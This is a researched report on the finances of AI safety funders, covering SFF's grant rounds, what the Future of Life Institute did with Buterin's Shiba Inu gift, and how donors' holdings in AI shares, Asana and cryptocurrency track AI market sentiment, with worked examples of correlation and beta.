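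The advances give grantees some protection against late cuts. In 2025, SFF had already distributed $6.7 million in Speculation Grants, nearly a fifth of the total, by the time it announced its recommendations. But the protection varies a lot between organisations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups, received a recommendation for $1.6 million, of which $1.39 million was a matching pledge. The remaining $215,000 had no matching condition and was exactly the amount of its advance. Tallinn said he tried matching pledges because SFF's funds were "getting ridiculously contested".

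### The size of SFF's rounds

The table combines the rounds in each year. The figures up to 2024 come from Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

| Year | SFF's estimate in advance | Total for the announced rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 (one round) | $1–2m | $2.0m |
| 2020 | $3.3–4.5m | $5.4m |
| 2021 | $17–22m | $19.4m |
| 2022 | $13–18m | $18.1m |
| 2023 | $19–31m | $42.3m |
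| 2024 | $6–19m | $24.0m |
| 2025 | $10–20m | $34.9m |
| 2026 (main round) | $14–28m | $63.1m |

The 2023 total includes $9.6 million that a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, organised and Tallinn asked SFF to include. The 2024 total is much lower than the $41 million SFF gave overall that year, presumably because SFF also makes grants outside its announced rounds. Tallinn's own total rose from 2023 to 2024, despite the apparent drop.

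None of the twelve rounds from 2019 to 2025 fell below SFF's estimate, and most exceeded it. The estimates seem deliberately low, but they are still the best guide to what an applicant can count on, because Tallinn has no obligation to exceed them.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund originally named Tallinn as its only funder for 2026 and expected to distribute $20–40 million. That included $6–12 million for three separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with results due by the end of November. After Moskovitz joined, the main round alone grew to $63.1 million, of which he funded $29.0 million.

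If Tallinn is paying for the rest, his contribution is $34.1 million, almost the same as in 2025. The growth in the main round has come from Moskovitz, whose known wealth is in technology shares. SFF's grantees now depend less on Tallinn's cryptocurrency than a year ago and more on Moskovitz's fortune, which already supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money.

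## What became of the Shiba Inu coins given to the Future of Life Institute?

FLI recorded Vitalik Buterin's 2021 gift of cryptocurrency at $665.9 million and got roughly $500 million for it. By the end of 2022 FLI held almost no cryptocurrency and had passed most of the money on to other organisations. The largest part that outsiders can trace went to the Lightcone Foundation, which invests mainly in publicly traded securities. FLI's budget therefore still depends on financial markets, though no longer on the price of Shiba Inu coins.

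### How Buterin came to own half of a coin

Shiba Inu is a meme coin, a cryptocurrency that people buy largely as a joke or in the hope that others will pay more for it. Its anonymous creator, Ryoshi, launched it in August 2020 and sent half of the supply, about 500 trillion coins, to Buterin. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires* describes this as a marketing stunt that let promoters boast that Buterin owned half the supply. It was also a gamble, because the coin would keep its price only if he didn't sell.

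By May 2021 Buterin's half was worth more than $11 billion on paper. McGregor, Lau and Mukherji (2021) reported in *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?* that he gave over 50 trillion coins, along with other meme coins, to an Indian Covid relief fund on 12 May. The gift was worth an estimated $1.2 billion. He gave another large block to FLI and destroyed about 410 trillion coins by sending them to an address that nobody can spend from.

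FLI was tiny at the time. According to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, it raised $482,479 in 2020 and paid no salaries. The gift was worth almost 1,400 times that year's income.

FLI probably received between 40 and 45 trillion coins. After the gift to India, the coins on the market were worth $7.6 billion, or about $0.000015 each. At that price, the $665.9 million gift to FLI would be 44 trillion coins. Subtracting the Indian gift and the destroyed coins from Buterin's original 500 trillion leaves about 40 trillion. Both calculations assume that the gift to FLI was all Shiba Inu, which may be slightly wrong.

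### Why a quoted price isn't cash

A coin's quoted price is the price of the latest trade, which may have involved only a few dollars. Selling a large holding takes many more buyers. An exchange lists buyers' offers in an order book, and each offer covers a limited number of coins. Once a seller has used up the best offers, the next coins sell for less. If there are few offers near the quoted price, the market is thin, and a big sale pushes the price down quickly.

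Suppose a charity owns one million coins with a quoted price of $1.00 and sells them all at once into this order book:

| Price offered | Coins wanted | Charity receives | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $0.90 | 100,000 | $90,000 | $190,000 |
| $0.75 | 200,000 | $150,000 | $340,000 |
| $0.50 | 300,000 | $150,000 | $490,000 |
| $0.25 | 300,000 | $75,000 | $565,000 |

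The charity gets $565,000 for coins with a quoted value of $1 million, and the last trade leaves the price at $0.25. Selling slowly could bring in more. If new buyers bought 100,000 coins every week at $0.90 each, the charity would have $900,000 after ten weeks. But the price might collapse in the meantime, and other holders who know a big seller is coming may try to sell first.

Many holders seem to have sold in May 2021. Shiba Inu fell 33% after Buterin's gift to the Indian fund, before the fund had sold much of it. The coin's market value dropped by nearly $4 billion, over three times the estimated value of the gift. Some of the fall probably had other causes, since ether fell 10% at about the same time. But two smaller meme coins that Buterin had also given to the fund, Akita Inu and Dogelon Mars, fell by 44% and 57%, so his gift was probably the main reason.

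Kris Marszalek, chief executive of the exchange Crypto.com, told McGregor and colleagues that the market was too thin to absorb 50 trillion coins and that the fund should sell slowly. Buterin was even more pessimistic. According to Particle News' *Vitalik Buterin breaks with Future of Life Institute over AI lobbying*, he expected sales to raise $10–25 million, at most 4% of the value FLI recorded.

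### What FLI got for the coins

FLI got far more for the coins than Buterin expected. Its 2021 tax return, reproduced on Intellispect's page *Future Of Life Institute*, shows a net loss of $123.6 million on asset sales. If FLI sold all the coins in 2021, it received about $542 million, or 81% of their recorded value.

The proceeds may have been lower, because FLI still held $123.9 million of unspecified "other assets" at the end of the year. If those were unsold coins, FLI had raised about $418 million in cash by then, or 77% of the recorded value of what it had sold. Buterin's figure of around $500 million falls between the two estimates.

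The $500 million is much more plausible as FLI's proceeds alone than as the combined proceeds of FLI and the Indian fund, which is how Particle News describes it. According to FLI's tax return, its total assets rose from $2.4 million at the end of 2020 to $537.2 million at the end of 2021, and it received only $4.6 million in cash gifts in 2021.

FLI probably sold most of the coins before October 2021. Shiba Inu soared that month and stayed well above its May price for the rest of the year, so selling then would have produced large gains, but FLI reported a loss. The yearly totals don't show the exact dates or which exchange or broker handled the sales. FLI spent only $2.5 million on everything except grants in 2021, and a separate 1% commission would have cost about $5 million, so whoever sold the coins must have charged less than that or taken their profit from the sale price.

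The boom also helps explain why Buterin's estimate was so low. When he made it, the coin had only just begun to attract large numbers of buyers. Binance, the biggest cryptocurrency exchange, had listed the coin two days before his gift to India, and other exchanges followed.

The next table values 44 trillion coins at approximate market prices on different dates. Except for FLI's proceeds, the figures are quoted values, so selling the coins would have raised less.

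| Date | Price per coin | Value of 44 trillion coins |
|---|---|---|
| Gift, May 2021 | $0.000015 | $666m |
| FLI's average, if it sold everything in 2021 | $0.000012 | $542m |
| Peak, October 2021 | $0.000086 | $3.8bn |
| End of 2021 | $0.000033 | $1.5bn |
| End of 2022 | $0.000008 | $350m |
| End of 2025 | $0.000007 | $310m |

FLI sold its coins far below their peak price, but nobody could have sold 44 trillion of them at the peak. If FLI had kept them until the end of 2025, they would have been worth a little over half of what it seems to have received for them in 2021. Selling early also gave it several years of income from other investments.

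### Where the money went

FLI gave away $13.4 million to three organisations in 2021. The largest grant was $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a Californian charity that runs donor-advised funds. At the end of the year FLI still had $335.0 million in "other securities", $78.0 million in cash and savings, and $123.9 million in other assets.

Most of this money left FLI's accounts in 2022. FLI's *Statements of Financial Position* shows that it granted $372.7 million to other charities that year. The grants and investment losses reduced its net assets from $537.1 million to $11.6 million.

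Two new nonprofits with close links to FLI received about half of the grants. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute* lists $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation and $25.0 million to establish the Future of Life Foundation. Kindora dates both grants to 2025, but the recipients' tax returns show that the money arrived in 2022. The Future of Life Foundation's return is on Cause IQ and Lightcone's is on Siviq, both databases of nonprofits.

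About $180 million of the 2022 grants is harder to trace, because Kindora's list has no other grant large enough to account for it. A donor-advised fund is a plausible destination, because FLI already used them. Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) lists $1 million each for the University of Cambridge and the Foresight Institute as an "amount recommended", which is how donor-advised funds describe their grants, and neither is on Kindora's list for that year. Lightcone also put $10 million into a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2022. None of this proves where the $180 million went. The sum is larger than what Lightcone received, so it greatly affects any estimate of how much of Buterin's gift remains.

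FLI's annual report disclosed little about these transfers. It put total spending for 2022 at $4.4 million and said FLI had covered it from its endowment. That total leaves out the $372.7 million of grants and is lower than the $6.3 million that the financial statements show for FLI's own programmes and administration.

InfluenceWatch's profile *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, which cites FLI's entry in the EU transparency register, reports that FLI converted most of the donation into an endowment. Lightcone almost certainly holds a large part of it, because FLI supplied nearly all of Lightcone's money.

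### What market exposure remained

Selling the coins ended FLI's exposure to the collapse of a single meme coin, but FLI took on other large risks. It lost $150.8 million on its investments in 2022, more than the $123.6 million it had lost by selling assets below their recorded value in 2021.

The loss equalled about a third of the securities and other assets FLI had at the start of the year. Large American shares lost about 18% in 2022, so an ordinary portfolio of shares and bonds can't easily explain the loss, but unsold cryptocurrency could. If FLI's $335.0 million of securities fell by 18%, they lost about $60 million. The other assets would then have lost the remaining $91 million, or 73% of their value, which is between ether's loss that year and Shiba Inu's. This estimate is rough because FLI transferred much of the portfolio during the year.

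FLI's own exposure to cryptocurrency had practically ended by December 2022, when it reported $28,400 of digital assets. Lightcone's $147.7 million was in more conventional investments:

| Lightcone's assets, end of 2022 | Value | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly traded securities | $129.5m | 88% |
| Stakes in private companies | $11.6m | 8% |
| Hedge funds | $6.5m | 4% |
| Other | $0.1m | under 1% |

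Lightcone doesn't have to list its publicly traded securities individually, and these can be shares or bonds. US law treats it as a supporting organisation, a charity that exists to help another charity, so it files a different return from the one that shows the Good Ventures Foundation's shares. Its exposure to AI companies could be anywhere from almost nothing to most of the portfolio.

Lightcone's growth suggests that it owned many shares. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* gives a newer figure for total assets, $174.4 million. The page dates its data to 2026, but the grants it lists match FLI's accounts for 2023 and 2024, so the figure is probably for the end of 2024. Over those two years Lightcone gave away about $46 million and received $6.5 million from FLI. If it received no other large gifts, its investments must have returned around 20% a year. The S&P 500 returned about 25% a year,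 while bonds returned far less.

### FLI's assets and spending today

The table combines FLI's tax returns and accounts.

| Year | Contributions received | Grants made | Other spending | Total assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $670.5m | $13.5m | $2.5m | $537.2m |
| 2022 | $0.02m | $372.7m | $6.3m | $11.8m |
| 2023 | $4.9m | $9.2m | $7.1m | $1.8m |
| 2024 | $21.1m | $7.3m | $10.1m | $6.3m |
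| 2025 | $45.2m | $26.7m | $19.5m | $5.7m |

Lightcone tops up FLI's accounts when FLI needs money. FLI received investments instead of cash, worth $4.25 million in 2023 and $21.05 million in 2024, according to its *Audited Financial Statements*. It sold most of them within the year. In 2025 it sold the last $3.7 million of its own investments. At the end of December it had $5.7 million in assets, of which $2.9 million was cash and most of the rest was prepaid expenses and money owed by related organisations. A market crash would therefore have little effect on FLI's own balance sheet, but it could greatly reduce what Lightcone can give.

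Grants made up 58% of the Future of Life Institute's spending in 2025. The next largest items in its audited accounts were marketing and communications at $5.8 million, payroll at $5.0 million, and legal and professional fees at $4.4 million.

This level of spending will be hard to sustain on Lightcone's known assets. Lightcone's 2025 grant to FLI was about a quarter of the $174.4 million it seems to have had at the start of the year. Without investment gains or new gifts, Lightcone could make a grant of that size every year for less than four years, even if it gave nothing to anyone else. The untraced $180 million could fund such grants for considerably longer if FLI or its related organisations still control it.

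### Buterin's break with FLI

Buterin distanced himself from FLI in a post on X on 13 March 2026, objecting that it had moved from a research-centred plan to cultural and political campaigning about AI. According to Particle News's summary, he argued that large, well-funded lobbying can produce fragile or authoritarian results, including pressure to ban open-source AI and rules that entrench one favoured provider. Buterin prefers an approach he calls d/acc, or defensive acceleration, which means funding open technologies that protect people. He had recently allocated about $40 million to such work, including secure hardware, cybersecurity and early pandemic detection.

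Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, and Max Tegmark, its president, had given a different history of the policy work in their introduction to the 2022 annual report. They wrote that it began in 2017, four years before Buterin's gift, and that FLI expanded it in 2022 and focused it on general-purpose AI. Much of that year's effort went into persuading European lawmakers to cover such systems in the EU's AI Act. FLI also states on its finances page that its own teams develop its policy positions and that Buterin has no role in its decisions.

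FLI's spending supports Buterin's account of the direction in which the organization changed. It spent $1.0 million on marketing and communications in 2023 and six times as much in 2025. The lobbying expenses it reports under US tax law rose from $89,004 in 2021 to $401,201 in 2024, according to Siviq. In 2024 it granted $365,000 to a collaboration with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley, and larger amounts to groups that work on policy, journalism and advocacy.

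But lobbying in the legal sense was only 2.3% of FLI's spending in 2024. Its best-paid contractor that year was Mithril Security, which received $1.5 million for research on securing computing hardware, close to what Buterin says he wants to fund. A communications firm came second, with $1.1 million. FLI has clearly put more of its money into public persuasion, but it hasn't given up research. Its accounts can't show whether the campaigning will have the authoritarian effects Buterin fears.

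Buterin has little power to change FLI's course, because he attached no conditions to the gift and FLI sold the coins long ago. If he had kept the coins and donated each year, he could have stopped in 2026. The early gift protected FLI from his change of mind and the later fall in the coin's price.

FLI has not found a donor to replace Buterin. It refuses donations from AI companies, including Anthropic, although Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor, is one of its five directors. Its contributions from sources other than Lightcone fell from about $625,000 in 2023 to $87,000 in 2024 and $37,000 in 2025.

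## How closely do these fortunes follow market sentiment about AI?

Anthropic shares and the AI shares on the Good Ventures Foundation's 2023 list rise and fall with AI sentiment, meaning investors' optimism or pessimism about profits from AI. Meta shares follow it only some of the time. Bitcoin and ether have usually dropped in the same sell-offs as technology shares, but the strength of the link has varied a lot. Asana shares, by contrast, have fallen when AI looked strong. This mix therefore gives the donors as a group a little protection against bad news about AI, but much less against a market-wide panic.

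### Correlation and beta

Both measures use returns, which are percentage changes in price over a day, a week or a month. The standard deviation of an asset's returns, written σ, measures how far they typically are from their average. The covariance of two assets is the mean, over all periods, of one asset's deviation from its average return multiplied by the other's. It is positive when the two assets' returns tend to be above or below average at the same time.

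Correlation = covariance of the two assets ÷ (σ of the first × σ of the second)

Beta = covariance of the asset and the index ÷ (σ of the index)²

Beta also equals the correlation times the asset's σ, divided by the index's σ. Suppose a coin's daily σ is 4%, a share index's is 1%, and their correlation is 0.5. The coin's beta is 0.5 × 4 ÷ 1 = 2, so when the index falls by 1%, the coin typically loses 2% more than it would if the index were flat.

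The square of the correlation gives the share of the coin's variance (σ²) that the index can account for, which here is only 25%. Share prices still matter to the coin's owner, because with a beta of 2, a 20% fall in the index would imply a 40% loss on the coin, in addition to any gains or losses from other causes.

Correlation also determines how much a donor gains by owning two assets instead of one:

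Portfolio variance = w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + 2w₁w₂ρσ₁σ₂

Here w is the share of the portfolio in each asset and ρ is the correlation between the two assets. Suppose a donor splits $1 billion equally between two assets that each have a yearly σ of 60%. If the correlation is 0.9, the portfolio's variance is 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.162 = 0.342. Its σ is the square root of that, about 58%, which is barely lower than the 60% for one asset alone.

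| Correlation | Portfolio's σ | Loss in a year one σ below zero return |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60% | $600m |
| 0.9 | 58% | $585m |
| 0.5 | 52% | $520m |
| 0 | 42% | $424m |
| −0.5 | 30% | $300m |

A donor who sold half of a technology holding and bought an asset with a 0.9 correlation to it would have reduced their loss in a bad year by only $15 million. Buying an equally volatile but uncorrelated asset would have reduced the loss by $176 million.

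### Three stand-ins for AI sentiment

No index measures AI sentiment directly, so anyone testing whether an asset's price follows it has to use a stand-in. The usual ones are Nvidia's share price, a basket of AI shares, and the Nasdaq-100, an index of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange.

The price of Nvidia shares is a popular measure of AI sentiment because Nvidia's chips run most AI data centres, but it also depends on events inside the company. Bomey (2026) reported in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* that the shares lost 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November 2026. Investors had doubts about AI spending, but they were also reacting to the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and an inquiry into its accounts. Deutscher (2026) reported in *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher* that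 the shares rose 30% on 23 November, the day Huang returned. That reversed about a third of the fall, so much of it probably had little to do with AI.

A basket of stocks reduces this problem. The best-known one is the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which covers 30 chip companies. These companies receive the money spent on AI, but the index leaves out the companies that buy the chips. The two groups' shares can move quite differently. On 25 November, Oracle fell 5% and Amazon 3%, while Broadcom barely moved and Dell rose. A broader basket could include both groups, but the result would then depend on who chose the companies.

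The Nasdaq-100 is the easiest stand-in because it has a long history and crypto researchers often compare bitcoin with it. But it is the least specific to AI of the three, since it includes companies such as the retailer Costco and also responds to interest rates and recessions. The chip index is probably best for judging a single day's AI news, and the Nasdaq-100 is more useful for comparing years.

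### Three sell-offs compared

Each of these episodes began with different news about AI. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value as investors reacted to a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that seemed to need far less computing power than its American rivals. In early February 2026, the cause was a set of plug-ins for Claude Cowork, an Anthropic tool that carries out office tasks. Some investors saw the tool as a replacement for widely used business software (Zahn, 2026, *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week*). On 20 November 2026, doubts about AI spending combined with news of the inquiry into Nvidia.

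| | 27 January 2025 | 30 January to 5 February 2026 | 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | about −2% | −3.7% |
| Nasdaq-100 | −3.0% | about −4% | −5.6% |
| Nvidia | −17% | about −10% | −14% |
| Meta | +1.9% | about −6% | almost −6% |
| Asana | no figure | −26% by 9 June | no figure |
| Bitcoin | about −3% | about −25% | no figure |
| Ether | about −4% | about −30% | no figure |
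| Anthropic | unlisted | unlisted | −8.5% |

The figures for 20 November come from *英伟达暴泻14%，Anthropic跌8.5%，纳指抹去年内涨幅* by the Chinese financial journalist 楚楚 (2026). The other figures are approximate market prices, except Asana's, which are closing prices. The crypto figures for January 2025 start on the previous Friday to match the share prices. Cryptocurrencies also fell on 20 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Slide 12% as AI Stock Rout Spreads Across Global Markets* (2026).

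Dividing an asset's return by the index's return gives a crude beta for one episode. Bitcoin's was about 1 against the Nasdaq-100 in January 2025 and about 6 a year later. Meta's was negative in the first episode and between 1 and 1.5 in the other two. A beta estimated from one of these sell-offs would have predicted the next one badly.

### The Good Ventures Foundation's AI shares

The foundation's 2023 list is a useful test because it gives the size of each holding. Daily figures for 20 November 2026 exist for seven of its sixteen AI companies: Microsoft, Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Micron and AMD. These seven made up about three quarters of the value of the foundation's AI holdings in June 2023. Held in the same proportions, they would have lost between 7% and 8% on 20 November, compared with 3.7% for the S&P 500.

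The declines varied widely around the average, with Nvidia and Micron each falling about 14% and Microsoft and Alphabet between 2% and 3%. The chip companies are much more sensitive to AI sentiment than the cloud companies, so the foundation's exposure depends heavily on which of them it still owns. If it has money in VARA's main AI fund, which lost 44% in July, its beta could be far higher than an estimate based on the 2023 list.

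### Meta buys AI as well as selling it

Meta gains from AI because better models help it choose which posts and advertisements to show people, but it also has to pay for the chips and data centres. News that AI is getting cheaper can therefore help Meta while hurting Nvidia, which is the most likely reason their shares moved in opposite directions on the day of the DeepSeek fall.

Investors have changed their minds about Meta's spending more than once. Its shares fell 11% on 30 October 2025, after it said that costs would grow much faster in 2026. A one-off tax charge of almost $16 billion also cut its reported profit, but such a charge matters much less for a company's future value. In January 2026 Meta said it planned to spend up to $135 billion that year, and its shares rose 10% the next day because advertising sales had been strong enough for investors to accept the spending.

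How Meta's share price responds to AI sentiment thus depends partly on the company's own results. High hopes for AI raise the price while advertising revenue grows, but when growth slows, the same spending plans look reckless to investors. A donor with Meta shares is safer than one with Nvidia shares if AI becomes cheap, but probably not if investors conclude that AI data centres won't earn back their cost, because Meta will have paid for many of them.

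On 13 November 2026, Meta rose 2.9% while Nvidia fell 2% and finished its worst week since April 2025, according to 钛媒体's *美股收评*, a Chinese market report. A week later, Meta fell along with everything else. Meta's shares can hold up for a day or two after bad news about chipmakers, but that is weak evidence of how they would perform in a long slump.

### Asana and the fear of replacement

Asana charges mostly per user, so a customer that replaces staff with AI needs fewer subscriptions. Customers might also stop paying for Asana altogether and use an AI model to organise their projects. If investors fear either outcome, stronger AI is likely to lower Asana's share price.

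The February 2026 sell-off was the industry's clearest case of share prices following sentiment about AI. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic's latest products cause stock market slump as traditional SaaS offerings questioned* (2026) put the loss in the S&P 500's software and services index at about 8%, or around $1 trillion since 28 January. Shares in LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, fell by almost a fifth. Some software shares partly recovered later that month, when Anthropic announced that Claude would connect to products from several of the companies it had seemed to threaten.

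Most of the fall in Asana's share price came before the new plug-ins. StockStory (2026) gave the price as $11.38 in mid-January, 53% below its February 2025 high, and described investors' worry that Asana's market was becoming a commodity business. By 30 January the price was $10.25.

A more direct test came on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Barchart's *Asana, Braze, and Akamai Shares Plummet, What You Need To Know* (2026) linked that afternoon's fall in Asana's shares to the release. The shares closed at $7.54, down 3.6%, according to FinancialContent's *Asana, Inc. Class A Common Stock (NYSE:ASAN) Stock Quote* (2026).

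A 3.6% loss is fairly ordinary for Asana. StockStory's *Why Asana (ASAN) Shares Are Sliding Today* (2026) counted 44 moves of more than 5% in a year, or about one every six trading days. The article covered a 14% fall on 4 September, after Asana forecast lower earnings per share for the next quarter than analysts had expected. On 2 December, the day after new results, the shares fell 8.7% between the opening and mid-afternoon. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Asana Drops 8.7% After Filing Q3 2027 Earnings Report* (2026) reported that Anthropic rose 4.5% that day.

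Dustin Moskovitz accepts part of the case against his company. In October 2025, Ben Thompson asked him in Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety* whether it would be a problem for Asana if its customers had fewer workers, and he answered, "I think that's real." Asana already charges for its AI features by use instead of by the number of users, and Moskovitz hoped to lower the price per user eventually, perhaps to zero. He argued that software companies are vulnerable mainly if they fail to adapt, and noted that leading AI laboratories were using Asana's tools on top of their own models. He has more than a billion dollars at stake in Asana, but the laboratories' use of its tools is reasonable evidence for his view. If the change in pricing works, stronger AI could eventually raise Asana's revenue, and its shares might start to rise and fall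 with market sentiment about AI.

For now, Asana shares look like a slight hedge against a fall in AI stocks caused by disappointment with the technology, because investors would then have less reason to think AI will replace business software. Asana opened at $10.36 on 2 December, about 37% above its closing price on 9 June, so the November sell-off had done it no obvious lasting harm. But the shares are a poor hedge for Moskovitz and Tuna, because the stake is small next to their other assets, most of the price swings come from Asana's own business, and a recession would hurt Asana's customers whatever its cause.

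### How bitcoin and ether move with shares

Bitcoin's price once moved almost independently of the stock market. Economists at the International Monetary Fund reported in January 2022 that the correlation between daily moves in bitcoin and the S&P 500 rose from 0.01 in 2017–2019 to 0.36 in 2020–2021. By then many investors owned both and traded them for the same reasons, such as changes in interest rates.

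Later estimates are often higher, but they are not all measuring the same thing. *Institutional Adoption and Correlation Dynamics* (2025) gives these figures for bitcoin against funds that track the two main indexes:

| Period | S&P 500 | Nasdaq-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2021 | 0.13 | −0.10 |
| 2021 to 2023, peak | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| 2024 | no figure | 0.87 |

The study attributes the rise to exchange-traded funds, which let investors buy bitcoin through an ordinary brokerage account, and to the Nasdaq-100's addition of MicroStrategy, a software company that owns a huge amount of bitcoin. The funds are a plausible explanation, but MicroStrategy's addition can't account for much of the 2024 figure, because the company joined the index only on 23 December of that year. The figures also exaggerate the trend, since a peak is nearly always higher than a typical value from the same period.

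A correlation of 0.87 would mean that the Nasdaq-100 could account for 76% of bitcoin's variance, which is hard to believe for daily returns. Some high figures come from comparing price levels instead of returns. For example, *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (2025) reports price correlations with the S&P 500 of 0.89 for bitcoin and 0.86 for ether. These were enough for its purpose of comparing the two coins with each other, but they are weak evidence of whether the coins would fall on the same day as shares.

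Two invented assets show why:

| Day | Price of A | Price of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $100 |
| 2 | $110 | $101 |
| 3 | $111 | $111 |
| 4 | $121 | $112 |
| 5 | $122 | $122 |

Both prices rise over the week, and the correlation between the price levels is 0.85. But A has its big gains on exactly the days when B hardly moves, so the correlation between their returns is close to −1. Comparing price levels will make any two assets that grow for several years look closely related.

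The same mistake can make bitcoin look riskier than it used to be. *The Impact of Bitcoin ETF Approval on Bitcoin's Hedging Properties* (2025) describes a significant increase in volatility after American regulators approved bitcoin funds in January 2024, based on a rise in the standard deviation of the price from about $7,000 to $9,900. But the average price had more than doubled, and the standard deviation of daily returns was about 3.2% both before and after the approval.

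The study measures correlation with a model called DCC-GARCH, a better method than the moving window of, say, 90 days that many analysts use. With a moving window, the result depends on the window's length, and a crash 89 days ago counts as much as one yesterday. DCC-GARCH first estimates how volatile each asset is on each day and adjusts the returns for that. It then estimates a correlation that changes daily and gives more weight to recent returns. This makes a few wild days less likely to look like a permanent change.

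Recent research supports a real but unstable link between bitcoin and shares. *Weekend Crypto Volatility and Monday Market Risk* (2026) summarises several studies, including one that also covered ether and gold, which found that the way bitcoin moves with shares changed after January 2024. But *Markovian Shock-Source Tracing and Multidimensional Asset Roles* (2026) cites work by Elsayed and colleagues, who found that bitcoin's links with shares, bonds, oil and gold were fairly weak over their full sample, although bitcoin passed more volatility on to other markets during the Covid period.

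Bitcoin's beta against the Nasdaq-100 is about 1 if their daily returns have a correlation of about 0.4, which is close to the IMF's older figure. This assumes a standard deviation of 3.2% for bitcoin and 1.3% for the index. With a correlation of 0.87, the beta would be about 2.1. The lower beta is a safer guess for ordinary days, but it may well be too low for a crash.

*Crashing Together, Rallying Apart* (2026) reviews earlier research and notes that cryptocurrencies are more strongly linked to one another in extreme moves than on average. It also cites a 2022 study by Hanif and colleagues, which found that falls spread mainly from shares to crypto. A donor like Jaan Tallinn therefore gets little protection in a crash from owning ether as well as bitcoin, and his coins are most likely to fall when his funds for start-ups are also under pressure. Ether fell further than bitcoin in both of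 the sell-offs with figures for the two coins.

The review adds that such studies can't tell whether one asset moves another or whether both respond to something else. The February 2026 sell-off illustrates this problem. Bitcoin lost about a quarter of its value in the week when investors sold software stocks, but it had already dropped below $80,000 over the weekend, when stock markets were closed. AI tools that can review contracts also gave investors no obvious reason to sell bitcoin. More likely, many traders had borrowed to buy it and had to sell when the price fell.

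The link may have become more direct since then. Bitcoin fell below $80,000 again on 26 October 2026, the same day that technology shares fell on worries about AI spending, according to Daodu (2026), in *Bitcoin Analysis*. This suggests that Tallinn's coins would not have protected him from the AI sell-off that autumn, though one day can't show that bitcoin now trades like a technology share.

### Why unlisted shares look calm

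Shares that don't trade have no daily price, so their owners don't see daily losses. Anthropic's valuation roughly tripled between its March and September 2025 funding rounds, but those two valuations don't show how much it would have fallen in a bad week in between. When Anthropic's plug-ins sent software shares down in February 2026, the company had no share price to reflect the benefit.

Investment funds that own unlisted companies have to estimate their value, usually every quarter, and the estimates tend to lag behind events. Suppose an appraiser moves only halfway from the old estimate to the true value each time:

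New estimate = ½ × true value + ½ × previous estimate

If a stake worth $100 million falls to $60 million and stays there, the appraiser reports $80 million after one quarter, $70 million after two and $65 million after three. If the Nasdaq-100 fell 20% in the first of those quarters, the stake's true beta was 2, but the reported value gives a beta of 1. A charity that relied on the reported value would think it had taken half as much risk as it had.

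This affects several of the donors' assets. The Good Ventures Foundation had more than $1 billion in private equity and venture capital in 2023, and Tallinn owns stakes in start-ups. The $222 billion figure for the OpenAI Foundation's stake is based on a valuation from March 2026, before the autumn sell-off. It stayed the same in November only because there had been no new funding round to update it. Buyers would surely have considered the price of Anthropic's shares before paying the March price for OpenAI's.

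### Anthropic since its listing

Anthropic stock is the most direct bet on AI among the donors' known assets, because AI is the company's whole business. If investors lost interest in AI, Meta would still sell advertisements and Microsoft would still sell office software.

Anthropic's first days on the market broadly fit this. Its shares fell 8.5% on 20 November, when Nvidia fell 14%. They fell sharply with Nvidia again on 24 November, as CNA's *Nvidia, Anthropic end sharply lower as AI selloff resumes* (2026) reported, and dropped below the offering price. The next day, however, they gained 1% while Nvidia lost 3.8%.

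It is too early to estimate reliably how closely Anthropic's shares follow the Nasdaq-100, because by 4 December there had been only ten daily returns since the first day of trading. If the correlation over those days were 0.6, the standard 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.05 (almost no correlation) to 0.89 (a very strong one). Newly listed shares are also unusual because few are available to trade, and the end of each lock-up period can move the price without any news about AI.

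A second complication is that Anthropic may be moving AI sentiment as well as following it. Mark Hackett, a strategist at the insurer Nationwide, told Bomey that the listing had become a turning point for sentiment, with Anthropic's slide "dragging the broader AI ecosystem lower". If he is right, Anthropic is a bigger risk to AI safety donors than its own fall suggests. A serious failure at the company could reduce the value of its co-founders' pledge, Moskovitz and Tuna's former stake and the Good Ventures Foundation's chip shares within the same week.

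Anthropic's value can also move differently from the rest of the industry's. If OpenAI released a much better model, chip shares might rise while Anthropic's value fell. The DeepSeek episode suggests that a cheap rival could hurt both Anthropic and Nvidia but help Meta. In that case, a fortune with shares in all three would be somewhat safer than one with only Anthropic shares.

### Separating market risk from AI risk

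Some falls in these fortunes have nothing to do with AI. A rise in interest rates, for example, usually lowers the price of shares in companies whose profits are expected far in the future, and often the price of cryptocurrency too. One way to separate AI-related risk from these other risks is to compare the share prices of AI companies with those of companies that have little connection to AI.

The table illustrates how this works on three days in November 2026. It subtracts the return of the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, from that of the chip index. The Dow is an imperfect benchmark because it includes Nvidia and Microsoft, but it has a smaller share of AI companies than the S&P 500.

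| | 13 November | 19 November | 20 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip index | −3.4% | −2.4% | −10.7% |
| Dow | +0.1% | −2.2% | −1.9% |
| Difference, in percentage points | −3.5 | −0.2 | −8.8 |
| Meta | +2.9% | −3.3% | almost −6% |

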